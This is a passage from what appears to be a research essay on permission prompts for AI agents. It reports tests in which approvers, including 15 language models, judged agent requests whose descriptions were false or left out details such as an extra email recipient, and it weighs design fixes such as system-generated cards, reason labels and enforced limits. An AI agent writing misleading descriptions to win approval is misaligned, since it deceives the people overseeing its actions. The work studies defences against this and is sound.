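By this estimate, for every additional 10% of decisions that depend on the agent's text, about five more unwanted actions in a hundred get through. The estimate applies only to these tests, in which the agent's text was always false.

The simulation also could not show any benefit from giving a reason. The simulated approvers knew the correct action in advance, so legitimate requests never puzzled them, and they completed all 97 harmless tasks without refusing anything they should have allowed. The director could well refuse access to /shared/reports if nobody explained why the agent needed it, and these tests do not measure the harm from such refusals.

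Removing the agent's text does not make an incomplete card safe. Kodathala and colleagues tested a card that showed only the payee and the amount. They used a third simulated approver, which read the prominent fields and sometimes overlooked differences. Even when the agent's text was truthful, 20% of the unwanted actions succeeded with this card, compared with 6% with the full card.

### Fifteen language models as approvers

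Some products, such as Claude Code in auto mode, already let a model approve requests. Kodathala and colleagues therefore also tested 15 language models from nine companies on a separate set of requests, with 23 that should be refused and 11 harmless ones that looked similar. They gave each model every request in three forms: the agent's description alone, the system-generated card with the agent's reason, and the card without the reason.

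The models refused 30% of the bad requests when they were given only the agent's description, and 98% when they were given the card and the reason. Every model did better with the card, since the highest refusal rate without it was 52% and the lowest with it was 90%.

In one of the requests, the agent asked to send an email to two recipients, one of whom the user had not named. The agent's description did not mention that recipient, and all 15 models approved the email. One model wrote, "The action matches the user's request exactly," which was a fair reading of what it had seen. When the card listed both recipients, all 15 refused.

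The agent's text sometimes helped. When it repeated a suspicious web address, the models refused 96% of the time even without the card. A reason that contains the important detail gives an approver something to check, but an approver who sees only the reason cannot know whether an important detail is missing.

The card also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests, while they refused none when they saw only the agent's description. Most of these refusals came from placeholder text, which the researchers had put in the messages to avoid using real content. Of the 103 mistaken refusals, 88 mentioned it, and without those the rate would have been about 2%. The placeholders do not explain the improvement on bad requests. Even if every refusal that mentioned one counted as a failure, the models would still have refused 92% of the bad requests.

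Removing the agent's reason from the card changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. These models evidently used the computed facts when they had them, unlike the simulated approver that trusted the agent's text.

The reason could still mislead people. A model processes the whole card every time, whereas a person may tire after 50 prompts. Kodathala and colleagues make no claim about how often people would notice the same problems, and they name a user study as the next step. They also used only 34 requests, which they wrote by hand.

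### What to do with the agent's reason

Leaving the reason out protects a user who would otherwise believe it and ignore the computed facts. But a puzzled director would probably ask the agent in the chat, where she would get the same reason without those facts beside it. The harness could help by displaying her original instruction instead. The instruction, the recipient and the attachment would probably be enough for the email to Amira, but the same approach would not work for the reports folder, because its connection to the task is in the project notes. Omitting the reason therefore works better for actions the user explicitly requested than for needs that come up along the way.

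A harness can also keep the reason but put it after the facts, or collapse it as ASU does. One worry is that users will open it mainly when the facts look odd, which is when a plausible story could do the most damage. But by then they have already noticed the oddity and know what the agent needs to explain. If the reason came first, they might never reach the facts. Kodathala and colleagues always put the reason last in their model tests, so their results don't show how much the order matters.

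Labelling the reason as the agent's addresses a known mistake about who wrote it. In the 2021 study by Elbitar and colleagues, 37% of participants thought the phone's operating system had written the app's reason. The researchers suggested introducing the reason with the app's name and the word "says", but did not test this. A label shows who wrote the reason but not whether it is true, and users may stop noticing a warning that appears on every prompt. However, it adds only a few words, and a user who thinks the harness wrote the reason has no cause to check it. A more informative label could separate the statements the harness has confirmed, such as a quotation from the notes, from those it has not.

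A separate model that writes the reason is less independent than it seems because, as with explanations of commands, anything that misled the agent can also mislead a second model that reads the same material. If the second model sees only the instruction and the computed facts, it cannot know why the agent needs the reports folder. It could still point out differences between the instruction and the facts: "You asked for a summary. This request also allows the agent to delete existing reports." The tests with 15 models suggest that current models are good at this comparison when they have the full facts. The prompt would still need to identify the sentence as a model's judgement.

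The agent could instead choose its purpose from a fixed list. Hong, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) designed Android prompts in which developers use a taxonomy of purposes to declare why an app uses sensitive data. An agent's list might include "save a result", "install a dependency" and "send information to someone". This would rule out reassuring phrases, and the harness could flag mismatches, such as a request to delete files to "save a result". The agent could still choose the wrong purpose, and a short list would not explain the connection to the project notes. But software can check a standard purpose much more easily than free text. Elbitar and colleagues (2025) recommended a structured format for apps' reasons partly so that software could check them on a large scale.

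The harness can also turn the agent's promises into limits when it is able to enforce them. If the agent writes that it will only add one new file, the harness could offer permission to create one file in /shared/reports, but not to change or delete any others. It could then state that limit in its own description, and the statement would be true whatever the agent intended. The director would still have to decide whether the summary belongs in that folder.
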